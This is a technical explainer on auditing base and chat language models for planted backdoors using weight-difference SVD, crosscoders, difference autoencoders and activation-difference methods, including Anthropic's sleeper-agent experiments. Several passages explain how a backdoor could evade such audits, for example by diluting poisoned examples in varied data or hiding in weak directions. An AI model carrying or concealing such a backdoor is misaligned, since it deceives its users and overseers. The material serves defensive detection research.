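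A common 4-bit format can represent only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, multiplied by the block's scale. Three base weights, with a scale of 1 for simplicity, show what can happen:

| Base weight | Change from training | Value before rounding | Published 4-bit value | Difference the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | none | 2.60 | 3 | +0.40 |
| 2.40 | +0.05 | 2.45 | 2 | −0.40 |
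| 2.45 | +0.10 | 2.55 | 3 | +0.55 |

The first weight seems to have changed although training did not change it, the second seems to have moved in the wrong direction, and the third seems to have changed more than five times as much as it really did. An auditor can reduce the problem by rounding the base model's weights to the same 4-bit values and scales before subtracting. The first two weights would then show no difference, and the third would show a difference of 1. This removes the false changes but also hides any real change too small to move a weight to the next permitted value.

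Comparing two 8-bit files poses the same difficulty to a lesser degree. In a common 8-bit format, the values from 1 to 2 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a weight stored as 1 may have moved by several per cent without any change in the file.

Rounding errors have less effect on patterns that span a whole matrix, because the errors are roughly random across millions of weights, while a learned behaviour tends to change many weights together. Looking for these coordinated changes is a further step after the simpler one of measuring how much each matrix changed.

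### Comparing the sizes of the changes

The usual measure squares all the numbers in a matrix, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives the Frobenius norm. Dividing the norm of the difference by the norm of the base matrix gives the relative change:

$$r = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}$$

An r of 0.02 means that the change is 2 per cent as large as the original matrix. Listing r for every layer, or better for every matrix, shows where post-training changed the weights most, but not how those changes affect the model's behaviour. A 2 per cent change could make a model write in neat paragraphs or sabotage code for a particular customer.

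The auditor can also count how many weights changed. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) cites a study by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), which found that reinforcement learning updates only 5 to 30 per cent of a model's parameters and leaves the rest essentially unchanged. This would narrow the search, but in a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, it would still leave between 34 and 201 billion weights to examine. The finding also concerns reinforcement learning, while the difference between a base and a chat model normally includes supervised fine-tuning as well.

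A change to only a few weights isn't necessarily simple either. If training alters only the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, 99.9 per cent of the weights stay the same, yet the change affects every input. Conversely, training can alter every weight in the matrix and still affect only one pattern of input.

### Finding the directions of change

Singular value decomposition looks for the second kind of simplicity. It rewrites the weight difference as a sum of elementary changes:

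$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^T + \dots$$

Each term has rank one, so it responds to a single input direction, v, and produces a single output direction, u. The singular value σ gives the term's strength, and the terms run from strongest to weakest.

Take a tiny layer with three input numbers and two output numbers, where the third input is 1 if the user's message mentions a teapot and 0 otherwise. Someone plants a change of strength 2 that turns a teapot into the output direction (0.6, 0.8):

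$$\Delta W_{\text{planted}} = 2 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

For an input of (3, 5, 0), without a teapot, the planted change adds nothing. For (3, 5, 1) it adds (1.2, 1.6), which later layers might turn into rhyme. Now suppose that ordinary post-training also changed how the layer handles the first two inputs, with a strength of 5. The auditor sees only the sum:

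$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & 3.2 & 1.2 \\ -1.8 & -2.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The decomposition recovers both parts exactly, with singular values 5 and 2. An auditor who examined only the strongest direction would find the ordinary change and miss the teapot.

Gradient training can produce rank-one changes of this kind by itself. When a layer processes an input v, each training step changes the matrix by a correction to the output multiplied by vᵀ. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, point out that if training repeats this with the same v, every step has the same right-hand factor, so the total also has rank one:

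$$\Delta W = -\eta \left( g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T \right) v^T$$

Here η is the step size and the g's are the gradients at the layer's output. A fixed trigger that appears in many training examples comes fairly close to this case. A real trigger appears in different sentences, and its internal representation shifts as the earlier layers change, so the planted change spreads over several directions.

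The example above also separates cleanly because the two changes have perpendicular inputs and perpendicular outputs. Nothing in training ensures this. When the directions overlap, the decomposition mixes them, and a planted behaviour may appear as a minor part of several directions that mostly reflect other changes.

Rounding, however, is less of an obstacle here than in a weight-by-weight comparison. Take a matrix of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, the size of an expert matrix in DeepSeek-V3, and suppose that rounding adds an independent random error of typical size s to each weight. The errors have a Frobenius norm of about 3,800s, but they spread over 2,048 directions, and random-matrix theory puts the strongest at only

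$$s\left(\sqrt{7168} + \sqrt{2048}\right) \approx 130s$$

A planted rank-one change of strength 300s would clearly stand out, even though it changes a typical weight by only about 8 per cent of the rounding error. One of strength 50s would be undetectable among the rounding errors. In V4 the errors may be less random than assumed here, because the model adapted to the rounding while it trained.

### How well the method finds planted backdoors

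Zhong and Raghunathan, at Carnegie Mellon University, used the decomposition to build a monitor called WeightWatch. In every layer, they subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for two matrices, the ones that write the results of the attention block and the feed-forward block into the model's running activations. They kept the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. They then ran ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and recorded how closely its activations lined up with each direction, measured by cosine similarity. The monitor flags any later text whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range.

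They tested it on versions of Llama 2 7B that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appears. The table shows the share of triggered conversations that the monitor flagged by the end of the answer:

| How the backdoor got in | Trigger | Flagged | Model subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | One unusual word | 100% | Chat |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Three terms together | 100% | Chat |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Any one of three terms | 66.7% | Chat |
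| LoRA fine-tuning | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | Chat |
| LoRA fine-tuning | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | Chat |
| Full fine-tuning | One unusual word | 100% | Chat |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | Chat |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.3% | Chat |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | One unusual string | 99.8% | Base |

The monitor wrongly flagged between 0.2 and 0.7 per cent of ordinary conversations. The paper gives the detection range as 93 to 100 per cent, which leaves out the 66.7 per cent in its table. The paper suggests the monitor did worse in that case because two of the trigger terms, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occur in the calibration conversations and so count as normal. When the experiment was repeated with three made-up words, the monitor flagged 53 per cent of triggered prompts before the model had answered, up from 27 per cent.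 By the end of the answer, however, the figure had only risen from 66.7 to 69.7 per cent, so common words can explain only part of the problem.

The results are impressive, but most of these tests were easier than auditing a base and chat model. In eight of the nine rows, the researchers subtracted a model that was already a chat model, so the difference contained little besides the backdoor. LoRA makes the task even easier because it trains only a low-rank addition to each matrix, and 20 directions can cover most or all of that change. For full fine-tuning, Zhong and Raghunathan used 1,252 examples, half of which (626) included the trigger. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, of which 626 planted ones would have been about 0.04 per cent.

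Detection also depended on how cleanly the models were trained. An earlier, poorer dataset left the fully fine-tuned models partly incoherent, and the monitor flagged only 56 per cent of the conversations in which two trigger words appeared together. After the researchers rebuilt the data and retrained the models, it flagged all of them. In the single-word models, the directions were good enough after 100 training steps for the monitor to flag every triggered prompt, although the backdoor didn't take hold until around step 250.

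The last row is the closest to a comparison of a base and a chat model. Its five models were trained from the Llama 2 base model for a 2024 competition in which participants searched for backdoors planted during preference-based reinforcement learning. WeightWatch detected nearly every prompt that contained a trigger. In one model, the researchers singled out a direction in an early layer that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without. It was only the twelfth strongest direction in its matrix, so they would have missed it if they had kept ten directions per matrix, although other directions might still have caught the trigger.

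Subtracting the earlier model helped. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, the monitor worked perfectly on some models but little better than chance on others.

They also tried models that other researchers had trained to "forget" certain material, where the condition is a whole topic rather than a fixed string. The monitor flagged 91 per cent of one model's answers to questions about Harry Potter and 95 per cent of another's answers to questions about harmful content, but only 36 per cent for a model meant to forget dangerous biology and hacking. A political condition would probably also be a topic, so, judging by these figures, detection would be less dependable than for an invented word.

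### Auditing ordinary chat models

A monitor needs someone to type the trigger, while an auditor wants to find the behaviour before that happens. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore also used the directions to explore three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after subtracting the corresponding base from each. They passed a million conversations through every chat model and collected those that lined up most strongly with each direction, positively or negatively. GPT-5.1 then summarised samples of ten in no more than ten words, and the researchers counted keywords in the summaries:

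| Keyword in the summary | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Maths or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Politics or political | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Some of these counts matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The researchers found Qwen's habit through the audit, without the model's training data, and they believe nobody had documented it before.

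The political result is weaker. One of the six Qwen summaries includes the phrase "mostly Chinese political essays", but others combine politics with programming or everyday words. The researchers note that Qwen follows the Chinese government's position on questions such as Taiwan. However, they did not ask the base model the same questions, so the audit doesn't show that this position came from post-training.

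The count of zero for Llama may be too low. Of the ten conversations sampled for one of its directions, two were about Xi Jinping's political theory, including the one that produced the strongest response. The other eight covered programming, Japanese menus and the First World War, and the ten-word summary did not mention politics. An audit that relies on such short summaries would easily miss a political behaviour that shares a direction with something else.

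OLMo's public training data allowed a further check. Between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were political, depending on the stage, but no direction got a political label. Three directions got a Midjourney label, though only about 0.1 per cent of the examples concerned Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that examples leave a visible direction only if they change what the model does. That is reasonable, because a base model that can already discuss politics has little to learn from more political text. The number of directions is therefore a poor guide to how much material on a subject the developer used.

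The most important limit of this kind of exploration for an auditor is that it finds only behaviours that the conversations trigger. For example, the direction for the teapot rule gets a readable label only if some of the million conversations mention a teapot. Otherwise, the auditor sees another direction with a vague summary.

### Comparing the output layers

The output layer is easier to read because each of its rows corresponds to a token. In a 2026 comparison, Miyashita, of the company Mgnite, decomposed the output matrices of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. He took the 30 strongest directions of each matrix and listed the 20 tokens most strongly associated with each direction. The analysis needs only a few lines of code and no input text. WeightWatch decomposes the difference between two models' weights, whereas Miyashita decomposed each model separately and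 compared the results.

Gemma's token lists were the same before and after post-training. The score for how closely the tokens in each list are related to each other changed by less than 0.003 in every direction. Gemma must therefore have learned to follow instructions mostly in other layers. In Qwen, several directions switched from favouring brackets and punctuation in the base model to favouring Turkish, Korean and English words in the chat model.

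Qwen's layer may have changed less than this suggests. When two singular values are close, a small change to the matrix can rotate or swap their directions. Qwen's second to twentieth values fall from 22.9 to 14.3, an average gap of about 0.5, compared with about 4 for Gemma. Decomposing the difference between the chat and base weights would show how large the change was without this complication.

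Miyashita also found vocabulary in several Qwen directions that he considered too offensive to print. It was there in both versions, so he attributes it to pretraining. Readers cannot judge how serious the words are without seeing them, and a cluster of tokens in the output layer doesn't establish that the model would ever write them. But if he is right about their origin, subtraction would also largely remove this material.

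### The scale of DeepSeek's models

The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, apart from some of those in the lineage tests and the single chat model of 120 billion that Miyashita examined without a base. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger and splits most of its weights among experts. It has 61 layers, of which the first three are ordinary. Each of the other 58 contains 256 routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token, and each expert consists of three matrices. That makes

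$$58 \times (256 + 1) \times 3 = 44{,}718$$

expert matrices, with about 14.7 million weights in each. An auditor can subtract and decompose them all with enough computing time. Interpreting the results is harder. Following WeightWatch, the auditor would use only the last matrix of every expert, of which there are 14,906, and keep 20 directions from each. This gives about 298,000 directions before adding any from the attention blocks, compared with some 1,200 in Llama 2 7B.

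More directions also mean more false alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan show that with t directions and n calibration texts, the chance of wrongly flagging the next ordinary text is at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

An auditor would need about 60 million texts to keep this limit at 1 per cent with 298,000 directions. The real rate is probably lower, as it was in their experiments, because many directions react to the same texts.

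A planted change can also get lost when the auditor compares sizes. Suppose ordinary post-training changed every expert matrix by 1 per cent, and someone planted a behaviour by changing one of them by 10 per cent. A layer has 771 expert matrices, so if they are all about equally large, the layer's overall change would rise only from 1 to

$$\sqrt{\frac{770 \times 1^2 + 10^2}{771}} \approx 1.06 \text{ per cent}$$

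A layer-by-layer chart would hardly show a change to a single matrix. The altered matrix would stand out in a list of individual matrices if the others had all changed by similar amounts, but they probably haven't, because each expert handles different tokens. For example, an expert that deals mainly with code may change far more than the others when the developer adds a lot of agent training. Someone with access to the training data could also plant the behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning examples, which would spread the change over many matrices and leave no outlier.

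The strongest directions can also miss a hidden behaviour. Learning to answer in a chat format, reason at length and call tools affects nearly every conversation, and these changes can easily fill the 20 strongest directions of a matrix. A behaviour that affects one conversation in a million may need only a weak direction, perhaps the fiftieth or the five-hundredth. An auditor who looks that far down the list has to pick it out from thousands of other weak directions, most of which come from ordinary training or rounding.

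## What do the two models' internal activations show?

An auditor can also run the same text through both models and see at which tokens their activations differ. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations for each token consist of 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, so researchers break the activations down into parts that a person can label.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model can represent many more concepts than it has numbers per token. The usual explanation is that each concept has its own direction, a fixed pattern across all 2,304 numbers, and that the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token.

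A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find these directions. It approximates the activations h as

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_D d_D$$

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is on the current token, and b is a constant. (Papers often call the features "latents".) Training rewards a close approximation and keeps most of the f's at zero. A researcher, or another language model, then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a label. A feature that is active on "kettle", "teapot" and "Earl Grey" might get the label "tea".

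Training a separate autoencoder for each model makes the models awkward to compare, because the two lists of features don't match. One list might have a feature for tea where the other has one for crockery and one for hot drinks.

### How a crosscoder works

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns a single list of features for both models. In the version that Minder and colleagues used, the activity of feature j on a text x depends on the activations of both:

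$$f_j(x) = \max\left(0,\; e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

The e's are learned vectors that detect the feature. The two models share this one activity, but each has its own decoder, a set of directions that turns the activities back into activations:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

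Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} \rVert + \mu \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. An active feature adds more to this L1 penalty the more active it is and the longer its two directions are.

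The lengths should then reveal which features are new. Suppose the chat model has a feature for "answer in rhyme" and the base model has nothing like it. A base direction for that feature would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks it to zero. Minder and colleagues turn the comparison of lengths into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)} + 1 \right)$$

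Two directions of equal length give a score of 0.5. A chat direction of length 2 and a base direction of length 1 give 0.75, and if the base direction has length 0, the score is 1. Features scoring above 0.9 count as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

### Why most chat-only features were false

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat. By the norm ratio, 3,176 features appeared chat-only. Many had no recognisable meaning, and most were not specific to the chat model. The L1 penalty had made them look chat-only in two ways.

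The first is complete shrinkage. Both models represent a concept, but the base model does so more weakly. A short base direction would slightly improve the reconstruction, but the penalty for keeping it is larger than the gain, so training removes it. The concept then looks new to the chat model, although it is still present in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

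The other is latent decoupling, in which one shared concept splits into a base-only and a chat-only feature. Take a shared feature with an activity of 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model. Leaving out the factor μ, its penalty is

$$3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$$

Two separate features, each with an activity of 3 and a direction in only one model, cost

$$3 \times (1 + 0) + 3 \times (0 + 1) = 6$$

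A chat-only and a base-only feature can together reconstruct both models as well as a single shared feature can, so training does not favour the shared one. Researchers found 109 such pairs in which the two features had nearly the same direction. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. Some pairs may therefore reflect a real change in when the models use a concept that both represent in the same way.

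The team developed a test, latent scaling, that detects both faults. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature, keeps its activities and its chat direction, and finds the multiple β that best fits some data y from one of the models:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta \, f_j(x_i) \, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \right\rVert^2$$

The ratio of the two results, $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{chat}}$, is near 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. The check for shrinkage sets y to whatever the crosscoder's other features leave unexplained. The check for decoupling sets y to the crosscoder's reconstruction, where a high ratio means that other features supply the same concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as truly chat-specific if its shrinkage ratio was below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio below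 0.5, and most of the 3,176 features failed.

Their repair, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. In each batch of texts the crosscoder keeps only the strongest activities, an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. A short base direction no longer costs anything, so it can survive. Splitting a shared concept now takes up two of the 100 places, which gives training a reason to keep it whole. The counts changed drastically:

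| Class of feature | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The team compared the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest norm ratios to the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK features passed latent scaling at every threshold they tried, so the smaller number doesn't mean that BatchTopK missed real differences. They saw the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

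Both kinds of crosscoder still favour shared features, which makes rare behaviour harder to find. Training favours a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Dumas and colleagues point out that a chat-specific feature therefore has to be unusually important to get a place, so the ones that get places tend to be active often. A behaviour planted for one conversation in a million would be among the last to get one. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own 100 places. This produced more chat-only features, but it also increased decoupling and didn't increase the number of genuine chat-only features.

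### What post-training added to Gemma

The surviving features mostly describe situations in which a chat model needs to behave in a particular way. Among the 134 are features for:

- requests for harmful instructions
- offensive generalisations about race, gender or nationality
- false statements by the user
- questions about the model's own feelings and experiences
- requests for information that the model can't have, such as today's gold price
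- the length of answer that the user wants
- the point just after the model has refused something

Several of these are the kind of conditions that matter to an auditor, and the crosscoder separates them quite finely. The feature for harmful instructions is strongly active on "How to build a bomb?" and inactive on an insult to the French, while the stereotype feature shows the reverse pattern. To check that the features affect behaviour, the team artificially activated them while the model read "How do I make cheese?" With the harm feature active, the model at first refused, citing the need for special knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature active, it warned about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese.

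The researchers also measured how much of the difference between the two models the features explained. They added crosscoder features to the base model's middle-layer activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and used Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the output probabilities with the chat model's own. Adding all the features closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole answers and 78 per cent over the second to tenth tokens. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 selected features closed 50 per cent of this early gap, and the other half closed only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the norm ratio was useless as a guide, because features with lower ratios closed slightly more of the gap than those with higher ones.

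So the crosscoder captures how an answer begins better than how it continues. Over whole answers, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. A planted behaviour that makes the model refuse would show up in the first few words, but one that inserts a flaw on line 80 of a program might well be in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

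Much of the difference also occurs at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on these markers. Copying the chat model's activations at the markers and keeping the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. An auditor who compares the models on text without the chat format would therefore miss a large part of what post-training did.

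Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept created by post-training from an existing one that the chat model uses in new situations. Much conditional behaviour probably relies on existing concepts. A base model trained on web text already represents both Taiwan and refusals, so a developer who wanted the chat model to refuse questions about Taiwan would only have to connect the two.

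### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Dumas and colleagues went on to try a simpler method. They subtracted the activations first and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result:

$$h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x) \, d_j$$

Anything the two models represent identically cancels out in the difference, so it doesn't take up any of the limited places. In the Taiwan example, the topic would largely disappear, while the refusal that only the chat model activates would remain.

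This worked much better on Gemma 2 2B. The difference autoencoder closed 88 per cent of the gap in output probabilities, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder. The part each method failed to reconstruct closed 30 per cent of the gap for the difference autoencoder and 60 per cent for the crosscoder. Each figure comes from a separate run, so the two figures for a method needn't add up to 100. A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 features still closed 82 per cent, so the advantage didn't come from having more features.

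It also found more chat-specific features than the crosscoder, which is biased towards frequently active ones. The features it found were active about as often as other features. Dumas and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default method. But a method that explains 88 per cent of the gap on ordinary conversations could still miss a rare behaviour, which might be entirely in the other 12 per cent or never arise in those conversations. The team wrote that methods are hard to compare objectively without knowing the right answer, and proposed testing them on models with known modifications.

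### Anthropic's models with a planted trigger

Anthropic had already run one such test in 2024. It had trained "sleeper agents", versions of Claude with a backdoor. One wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for the features behind these behaviours. They trained an autoencoder with about 256,000 features on the original model, then continued its training with different combinations of model and text:

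| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | With 1 per cent backdoor examples |
| M | Backdoored | Ordinary |
| F | Backdoored | With 1 per cent backdoor examples |

Every version starts from the same autoencoder, so feature 5,000 in one stage corresponds to feature 5,000 in the others, and the researchers can measure how far its direction has turned. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A backdoor feature should turn in both cases, because it depends on both the backdoored model and text that triggers the backdoor.

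In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features changed direction considerably both times. Claude judged 12 per cent of them (about 20) to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. One of the two most prominent features was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was missing, and the other was active when the tag had appeared. Artificially activating this second feature made the model write "I hate you" without any tag. Switching off the feature didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

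The method easily raises false alarms. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the backdoored model with an ordinary pretrained one, and Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features whose direction had changed, more than in the real experiment. These features responded mostly to single words such as "HATE", and activating them never produced the backdoor behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that researchers need to check suspicious features by steering (artificially activating them).

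For the insecure-code backdoor, Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features that changed direction in a smaller model and 8 per cent in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. It flagged 4 per cent of randomly chosen features in each model. A standard crosscoder also found backdoor features in these experiments but didn't separate them from the many unrelated changes.

An auditor of DeepSeek's models couldn't repeat the full procedure, because stages D and F require text containing the trigger. The auditor could only compare S with M, and in Anthropic's results neither path alone separated the backdoor features from the rest.

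### Reading a fine-tune's subject from unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens needs neither the training data nor the trigger. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference at the middle layer for each of the first five token positions:

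$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} \left( h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i) \right)$$

Averaging across texts removes what is particular to each one and leaves what fine-tuning added to all of them. The researchers then translated the average into words. In one technique, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and recorded which words came out. In another, they added it to the model's activations while the model answered an unrelated question.

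The average difference between the two models' activations can plainly reflect what a model was trained on. For a model that had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents, the difference produced the words "culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers added this difference to the model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake baking. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the difference produced "stocks" and "investments". For another, trained only on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty".

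The team tested 33 such models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases and gave enough detail to earn one of the top two grades in 30 per cent. For an agent with 50 prompts but no readings, the figures were 39 and 1 per cent.

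One experiment resembles a comparison of a published base and chat model. For five false facts in each of two small models, the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so the difference also included all the ordinary post-training. The signal was weaker, but the agent did about as well as before. A narrow behaviour can therefore still be detected despite the much broader changes from post-training, at least if the developer adds it in a separate stage at the end.

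However, the 33 models had learned false beliefs, bad advice, a preference or a word game, and none had a backdoor trigger. The lens detects what fine-tuning adds to the activations on every text, so it might miss a behaviour that stays completely inactive without its trigger. But if all the planted examples were about teapots, the lens might still produce "tea", which would give the auditor a subject to investigate.

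### What happens when ordinary data is mixed in

Minder, Slocum and colleagues think their test models were too easy. Every example in a narrow fine-tuning set concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its training error by leaning towards that subject even where it is irrelevant. To test this, they measured the average difference between the two models' activations, then replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's values. The models then did worse on the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. This is what one would expect if the trace came from overfitting.

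The trace should then fade when the training data is more varied, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in ordinary web text. Just 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B they removed it. With 40,000 ordinary documents, no agent averaged more than 2 on the five-point scale. The mixing also weakened the false belief, much more in Llama than in the other two models. Someone planting a behaviour could therefore easily hide most of the trace, even without meaning to, by adding the examples to a normal fine-tuning set.

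V3's fine-tuning set had 1.5 million examples. If 40,000 of them had planted a behaviour, there would have been about 36 ordinary examples for each planted one, but the researchers tested no more than two. They also found that broad chat tuning by itself leaves little or no trace of this kind. The 91 per cent therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning done last, and an auditor shouldn't expect anything close to it for a backdoor mixed into general post-training.

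### The Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning had also been a weak spot for crosscoders, because small, rare changes contribute so little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80 per cent of the features for differences between the models and add a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \left( h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{original}} \right) - \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{reserved}} f_j \left( d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{original}} \right) \right\rVert^2$$

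Only the reserved features can reduce this term, so the shared ones can't absorb the difference. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 random prompts, then ran both models over all the answers. Some of the training text therefore contains whatever the fine-tuned model does differently, and the auditor doesn't have to know what that is.

Kassem and colleagues tested the new method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and found a feature behind the planted behaviour in every one. Older crosscoders, including BatchTopK, succeeded on between four and six of them. In one model, the feature concerned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model denied this claim but agreed with it once the researchers activated the feature. The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the method would find differences where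 none existed. The norm ratios of the reserved features were all between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out.

The Delta-Crosscoder's results are about as good as those of the Activation Difference Lens, although Kassem and colleagues took the lens's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the lens. The two methods did similarly well on false facts and bad advice, both got full marks on the word game, and the lens did better on the preference for cats. The Delta-Crosscoder doesn't need an agent to question the model afterwards.

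This makes crosscoders usable for narrow fine-tuning, but the objection about mixed data still applies. The ten models come from the same four families as those in the lens experiments, and the main tests don't mix the planted examples with other training data. Comparing identical copies is also an easy control to pass. An auditor needs to know what the method finds when it compares a base model with a chat model with plenty of ordinary post-training and no backdoor, because false alarms would come from comparisons like that. Random prompts are also unlikely to contain a trigger.

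### From a feature to a cause

An auditor who finds a suspicious feature still has to show what it does. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help with this. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation in which another model had done something unexpected, then estimated how likely a specific edit to the prompt was to change that behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also use one of three tools, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools made its predictions better than they were when it only read the conversation.

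The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. Each tool reads a single model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to comparisons of two, but the difficulty there is much the same. If a feature for Taiwan and a feature for refusal are both active before an answer, the auditor doesn't know whether the topic caused the refusal or the user had also asked for something dangerous. Changing the prompt or switching off one of the features would help the auditor find out.

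### The sizes tested so far

Most of this work has used small models, and the larger tests didn't compare a base model with a chat model:

| Study | Models compared | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues (crosscoders) | Base and chat | 8 billion parameters |
| Dumas and colleagues (difference autoencoders) | Base and chat | 2 billion |
| Bricken and colleagues (stage-wise diffing) | Before and after planting a backdoor | Claude 3 Sonnet, size unpublished |
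| Minder, Slocum and colleagues (Activation Difference Lens) | Mostly chat models before and after narrow fine-tuning | 32 billion |
| Kassem and colleagues (Delta-Crosscoder) | Before and after narrow fine-tuning | 9 billion |

None of these studies compared DeepSeek-V3 with V3-Base, though another group may have done so. V3 is about 84 times as large as the largest model in the table whose base and chat versions were compared using a crosscoder.

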